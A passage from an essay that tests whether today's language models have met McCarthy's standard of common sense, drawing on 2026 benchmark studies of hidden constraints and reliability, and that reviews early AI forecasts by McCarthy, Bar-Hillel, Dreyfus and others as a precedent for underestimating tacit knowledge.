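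Of 10,000 people who answered the question through an online platform, only 71.5 percent correctly chose driving. Wunderlich pointed out that GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, did about as well. The comparison is loose, because each person answered only once, and most of those who were right might well be right every time. Some of those who were wrong may have pressed a button without thinking. Still, a wrong answer to this one question can't show that a model lacks common sense, unless it also shows that more than a quarter of the people asked lack it.

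### Removing the constraint

A right answer is not conclusive either. A model might recommend driving to the car wash because it has worked out that the car needs to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these explanations by changing the question so that the car was no longer needed. Someone going only to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still recommends driving has not understood why driving was right in the original question.

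They built 100 pairs of questions, called CORE-100, in which the two versions differ by as little as one word. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can easily carry. Each question offers two actions. One satisfies the constraint, and the other is the tempting shortcut. The researchers measured selectivity, S:

S = P(constrained action when the constraint applies) − P(same action when it is removed)

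A perfect model scores 1. A model that always recommends the constrained action scores 0, even though it answers every question with a real constraint correctly. These are some of the results:

| | Chose constrained action when needed | Chose it when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
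| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models that passed Wunderlich's test every time. It also had a perfect score on the CORE-100 questions where a constraint applied, but it chose the constrained action in 18 percent of the cases where none applied, and ranked fourth of the ten models in selectivity. All ten made this mistake more often than they missed a real constraint. A test that includes only questions where a constraint applies therefore makes all of them look better than they are.

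Li and colleagues dropped the questions on which their raters disagreed, so the human figure makes people look more consistent than they would be on a fresh set. One model still matched that figure, and several others came close.

The models did worst on the kind of question that started the discussion, in which something must be physically present at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. They chose the action this required in 73 percent of cases on average, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of constraint. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46 percent of the time.

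Li and colleagues also examined how distance affects the answer. For seven open-weight models, they calculated a score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would stay at about the same level below zero at every distance.

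No model behaved like this. The score for the car wash fell with distance much as the score for the coffee shop did, but it started lower. The purpose of the trip shifted the models towards driving but did not determine their choice. Six of the seven models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but its score still fell as the distance grew, and it only barely favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its right answers therefore seem to be due in large part to a generally weak preference for walking. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write out its reasoning, the same model was right in only one run out of ten.

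The distance experiment is limited because the researchers read off the probabilities without letting the models write any reasoning first. It therefore measures something like a first reaction, and a model that works through the problem before answering might treat the constraint quite differently. The seven models were also far from the strongest available. The CORE-100 results come from stronger models that wrote their own answers, but these were versions available in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Neither experiment measures how well the newest models handle hidden constraints.

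One remedy is to tell the model to think about what the task requires. Wu and colleagues reported that similar short instructions greatly reduced failures on their impossible requests. Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, including one to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it raised selectivity by 0.041. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions hardly changed its answers when a constraint applied, but made it more often apply constraints that were absent.

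The two studies' results may differ because of how they scored the models. Every request in Wu and colleagues' collection contains a trap, so an instruction that makes a model more cautious about all requests will raise its score. With paired questions, the added caution lowers the score on one question as much as it raises it on the other.

### Reliability

A model that usually finds the relevant fact may still miss it on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study published in November, measured how consistently 18 models could do elementary tasks. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each containing four variations on the same task. The strictest score credits a model with a family only if it succeeds consistently across the variations and repeated attempts.

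The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the individual prompts correctly but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4 percent, as Faisal reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). Weaker models fell much further, in one case to 18.6 percent. The best models solved at least one version of every task, so their failures came from inconsistency and not from a complete inability to do the task.

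Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt for the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the prompts harder for models than a random selection of easy questions. The exam therefore does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

It is also not mainly a test of common sense. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. In one prompt, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. We would not normally say that a person who miscounted them lacked common sense. Only four of the 136 families come under common-sense and physical reasoning, and two more under cause and effect, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about everyday reasoning.

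SimpleBench is more relevant to common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, describes the test in *SimpleBench* as 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7 percent, and by November 2025 the leading model had reached 76.4 percent.

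Models have since caught up with people on SimpleBench, and the team behind the test has crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, listed the scores as of 8 September: 86.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5 for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Tabbit said it could not recheck these figures, but they fit the team's correction.

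The best models' lead over people is too small to be strong evidence that they are better. The nine participants each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if those answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the human average is about 2.5 percentage points, and Claude Fable 5.1 was only 2.9 points ahead. The best models now seem to do about as well as this small group on questions chosen to be hard for models, whereas two years earlier they were 42 points behind.

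### Solved or sidestepped?

The strongest evidence that language models have solved McCarthy's problem is their ability to take advice. The Advice Taker's users would have had to write in a logical notation, whereas a language model accepts and can use ordinary sentences on almost any subject. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the hidden constraint, such as that a couch is far too heavy to carry, the models that had most often missed the constraint improved. An equally long clause about the colour of the couch's cover made almost no difference.

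Models are worse at recognising when advice does not apply. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers and gave it the constraint from the original version of each question. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong, although those versions did not include the constraint. It made no mistakes when it was not given the constraint. The grading instructions partly caused the errors, because they also described the tempting answer as a shortcut. But the Advice Taker was supposed to reason about whether a premise applied, and a human grader would probably have noticed that the question had changed.

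McCarthy's definition also requires a program to draw a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences. Those who consider the problem solved can point out that no logic-based program ever answered questions it had not been prepared for on as many subjects as language models do. One model performed as well as human raters on questions with hidden constraints, and the leading models score as well as people on SimpleBench. McCarthy never required perfection, and people make mistakes too, as the car-wash survey showed.

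The best reply is that a model may give the right answer without working out what follows from the facts. Because the car must be at the car wash, walking will not work, whatever the distance. In the distance experiment, the models appeared to weigh this requirement against how far away the car wash was. This is strong evidence about the quick reactions of those seven models, but weaker evidence about the best models, which can reason at length. A mere preference for the cautious answer also does not easily explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's high selectivity.

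The main argument that language models have sidestepped McCarthy's problem is that they do not represent knowledge explicitly. McCarthy wanted the program's knowledge, and even its rules of thumb, to be statements that a user could add to or correct. A language model's everyday knowledge is stored in billions of numerical parameters. No one can look up what the model encodes about where a car must be to be washed, or correct it by editing a sentence. A model can generate reasons for an answer, but the same argument led Sonar to recommend driving in one run and walking in a later one, which suggests that the stated reasons do not always determine the answer. In Cyc, a conclusion depends on the facts and rules in its recorded chain of reasoning.

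Recent models can produce explicit representations when a task requires them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote down how the games worked as logical rules, in a shorthand it devised itself, and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. This is much closer to what McCarthy had in mind, but the rules described only the games the model was playing. The everyday knowledge that language models use in new situations is still in their parameters, and nobody has had to write it down as axioms.

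How much it matters that language models store knowledge in unreadable parameters depends on why one wanted explicit representation. McCarthy defined common sense only by the consequences a program draws, so a system that reliably drew them from such parameters would satisfy his definition. But he also wanted programs to be easy to instruct and to improve one fact at a time. Language models are now largely easy to instruct. A user can also correct a fact within a conversation, but the correction usually does not carry over to the next one.

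## The episode as a precedent for underestimating tacit knowledge

Critics of AI forecasts often cite the field's early history as a warning about tacit knowledge. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers made a small example work, sometimes only on paper.
2. They assumed that the rest was mostly a matter of adding facts.
3. They overlooked how much unstated knowledge people use, because people use it without effort.
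4. Today's researchers also extrapolate from early successes, so they may be making the same mistake.

We can check claims about the early researchers against what they wrote. Applying those claims to today's researchers relies on an analogy, which is weaker if the evidence or the methods are very different.

### Who makes the argument

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT in the early 1960s, argued in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people rarely follow rules when they drive home or recognise a face. They respond to the situation against a background of habits, bodily skills and culture, and he did not believe anyone could turn this background into symbols. One of his main examples of AI researchers underestimating the problem was Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

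In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the underlying mistake. The first-step fallacy is to treat a limited early success as progress towards a distant goal without evidence that the same approach can reach it. Bar-Hillel made a similar complaint about the Advice Taker in 1958, saying that he still needed persuading that McCarthy had taken even the first step.

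The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed the first-step fallacy in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She added that researchers tend to assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. Her evidence is the whole field's history of high hopes followed by disappointment. Her slides on the subject quote forecasts by Minsky, Simon and Claude Shannon, then McCarthy's 2006 admission that "AI was harder than we thought".

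The economist David Autor made a related point in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). The paradox is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. If nobody can state the rules for a task, a programmer cannot code them. Autor used this to explain why jobs that need judgement and common sense had resisted automation, so his claim is about work rather than the foresight of AI researchers. Yuxi Liu's 2025 obituary for Cyc is mainly a warning about a method. It presents the project as a failed attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic.

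These writers base their case on Cyc, the founders' forecasts or the field as a whole, rather than on the Advice Taker. This is sensible, because the Advice Taker was never built, so it could not have failed and is evidence only of what McCarthy expected.

### What the early researchers expected

McCarthy's expectations were mixed. He warned in the 1958 proposal that people might not realise how far machines were from learning as well as humans do, but he also told Bar-Hillel that complexity would be easy to add once the conceptual difficulties were solved. The second remark matches the assumption that the rest was a matter of adding facts, with one important qualification, which is that he did not say the conceptual difficulties would be easy.

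Some evidence suggests that McCarthy was once more optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as writing that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec published this 25 years later, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast in McCarthy's own words.

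By the end of that decade McCarthy had become cautious. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1973), he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a project likely to produce it by a set time. He compared the difficulty to that of using DNA to design an artificial animal that would have specified properties and breed true. Muehlhauser found that McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take from five to 500 years.

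McCarthy repeated that range in McCarthy (1987), *AI: The Second Wave*, a set of answers for an interview, and in his 2004 slides. McCarthy (1989), in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, called the goal "probably far off". McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, declined to give a date because most researchers thought fundamental new ideas were needed, and named common sense as the area in which AI was farthest from human level. A range of five to 500 years is almost impossible to get wrong, so it earns him little credit as a forecaster, but it also does not show the overconfidence that the critics describe.

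Other founders fit the description better. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994.

Muehlhauser concluded that hopes for AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate them. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

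Simon's best-known forecast, which Mitchell's slides include, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some unstructured problem solving or face-to-face service. The technical forecast was wrong, but Simon recognized that some things people do easily would be relatively expensive to automate.

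A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a broader picture than quotations from famous people. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

### Amount, method and date

The early researchers could have been wrong about how much knowledge a machine needs, how to supply it, or how long the work would take. People who cite the episode as a precedent tend to treat these as one error, although a person can make any of them without the others.

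Cyc is the best example of underestimating how much knowledge common sense requires, since it fell short of its goal even with thirty times the planned number of axioms. But it may be that no number of hand-written assertions would have been enough, in which case the mistake was in the method.

Lenat's defenders can point out that he recalled, ten years later, having begun with little hope of success. But *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the Dartmouth conference of 1956, gives a good reason to discount such recollections. People unconsciously revise their memories of what they predicted, so only the forecast written at the time should count. The 1985 paper set out a schedule for the work, but this does not show how likely its authors thought they were to meet it.

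McCarthy never estimated how many facts common sense requires. The closest he came was a remark in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough for intelligence, if only people had known how to program them. The systems that now answer everyday questions use far more computing power than those computers had. This doesn't prove that a much smaller program is impossible, but nobody has found one, and McCarthy probably underestimated the scale of the task.

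McCarthy's clearest error was about method. In the 1950s he had proposed that researchers work out what a machine has to know before worrying about how it would search, and he regretted that few had followed him. In 1973 he called progress in theory disappointingly slow and blamed wrong or inadequate ideas for keeping people from the right problems. In slides from 2004 he denied that more of the same, including bigger neural networks, would lead to human-level AI. Much bigger neural networks, trained on text, later acquired more usable everyday knowledge than any system built on his approach. He had, however, allowed in 2007 that a machine that improved itself by reading would eventually work.

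### The sceptics' forecasts

If the optimists' mistakes count as evidence about expert judgement, so do the sceptics'. Bar-Hillel is the most instructive sceptic because he had worked on machine translation at MIT from 1951 and knew the obstacles well. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that could learn, or both. This was a good guess, since a language model with 72 billion parameters, stored at the common 16 bits each, takes up about 1.2 trillion bits and acquires its contents by learning.

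Seven years later Bar-Hillel was much more pessimistic. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out.

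Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why one could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he called this idea "utterly chimerical" because the facts a person knows are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. McCarthy had made the same point about inference to him after the Teddington talk, so Bar-Hillel evidently did not count the Advice Taker as a serious proposal.

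The argument shows that a list of facts is not enough. As Macklovitch (1995) observed, the pen example requires both knowledge of sizes and the ability to reason with it. But this does not show that no program could have both, and the chair example is a poor one because comparing numbers is among the easiest things to program.

Bar-Hillel's position on learning also shifted. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the full report to which the demonstration was an appendix, described high-quality automatic translation as unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Yet elsewhere in the report he wrote that machines that could not learn would never translate consistently well, which seems to allow that learning machines might.

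In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) rejected the proposal that computers might discover the rules of grammar by going over large texts. He called such talk irresponsible and "induction" a magic word. Children can do it, he argued, because evolution has given them a brain specialised for language. He limited his claim to learning machines built on known principles, and one could say in his defence that nobody in 1962 knew how to train a large neural network. But in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) included no such limit when he wrote that the quality of machine translation would never approach that of qualified translators. This forecast was wrong, since machine translation now comes close to professional quality for many kinds of text.

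Some of his narrower warnings have lasted better. One was about what he called the 80% fallacy. A program that reduces the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty seems to have solved most of the problem, but the remaining 20 percent may take many times as much effort as the first 80. The gap between language models' average scores and their consistency scores is a problem of this kind. He also warned that smooth output that is only 95 percent correct is dangerous, because readers get few clues that something is wrong. This fairly describes the mistakes language models make.

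Later sceptics repeated the error about learning. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, agreed with Bar-Hillel that nobody could assemble a complete database of world knowledge, although he thought incomplete ones were useful. He expected the open-endedness of language to defeat statistical methods too, and thought a shortage of bilingual texts would also hinder them. But he was uneasy about the precedent of chess, in which programs with little knowledge of strategy were already beating programs with more. Lenat made a similar error when he claimed that statistics could not resolve an ambiguous pronoun.

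Dreyfus's record is harder to judge. He mainly criticized the use of explicit symbols, and the success of neural networks is compatible with much of that criticism. But according to Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus also argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, but if his summary is fair, Dreyfus was wrong on this point, because robots have since played table tennis against people.

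### What learning from text refutes

Bar-Hillel and Lenat both argued that people use a great deal of unstated knowledge, and concluded that a machine could get it only if people first wrote it down. Language models refute that conclusion. Hardly anyone writes that playpens are bigger than toy boxes, but people write about children sitting in playpens and about pens in pockets. A model that learns to predict such sentences can pick up the relative sizes without anyone stating them.

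Polanyi's paradox still holds, because it concerns what people can put into words, not what a machine can learn. Autor had already described machine learning as a possible way around it, since a program can infer from examples the rules that nobody can state. He left open whether this would work in general or would give answers that are right on average but miss important exceptions.

Language models also don't show that tacit knowledge is easy to acquire. Bar-Hillel estimated that children master most of their grammar by the age of four or five, after a few hundred thousand utterances, or perhaps a few million words. Large models train on trillions of words, roughly a million times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since they learn much besides grammar from that text, but it suggests that extracting the knowledge takes a lot of data even when nobody has to write it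 out as axioms. Some tacit knowledge also leaves few traces in writing. For example, a model can learn to describe cycling without learning how to balance on a bicycle.

### How far the precedent reaches

The value of this history as a precedent depends on how the cases were chosen. A list of optimists' failed predictions does not show how often experts in general expect too much. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He also found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

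One could also easily list forecasts that were too cautious, such as Bar-Hillel's on translation and McCarthy's on neural networks. McCarthy's 2007 remark about the board game Go might also belong on the list. He said that programs were very bad at it despite considerable effort, and that research would overcome this weakness "sooner or later". Nine years later, a program beat one of the world's best players.

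The Advice Taker and Cyc also both depended on hand-written knowledge, so they aren't independent cases. If that dependence was the mistake, the two projects count as only one precedent. Language models don't depend on hand-written knowledge, and the evidence for their abilities goes far beyond a single example on paper.

Someone who thinks today's researchers underestimate tacit knowledge therefore needs to say what current models lack. It might be knowledge that people never put into text, or the ability to apply known facts whenever they matter. Both are reasonable suspicions, and experiments on current models can test them much better than an analogy with 1958.

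The episode does support a narrower lesson. A worked example with hand-picked premises is very poor evidence of how much effort a general system will take, because it leaves out the work of finding the premises. A better measure is how the difficulty grows as examples are added, which Lenat's team proposed to track with its encyclopedia articles. Claims of impossibility call for similar caution. Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of 1960 could not supply a machine with everyday knowledge, but wrong to conclude that no imaginable method could.
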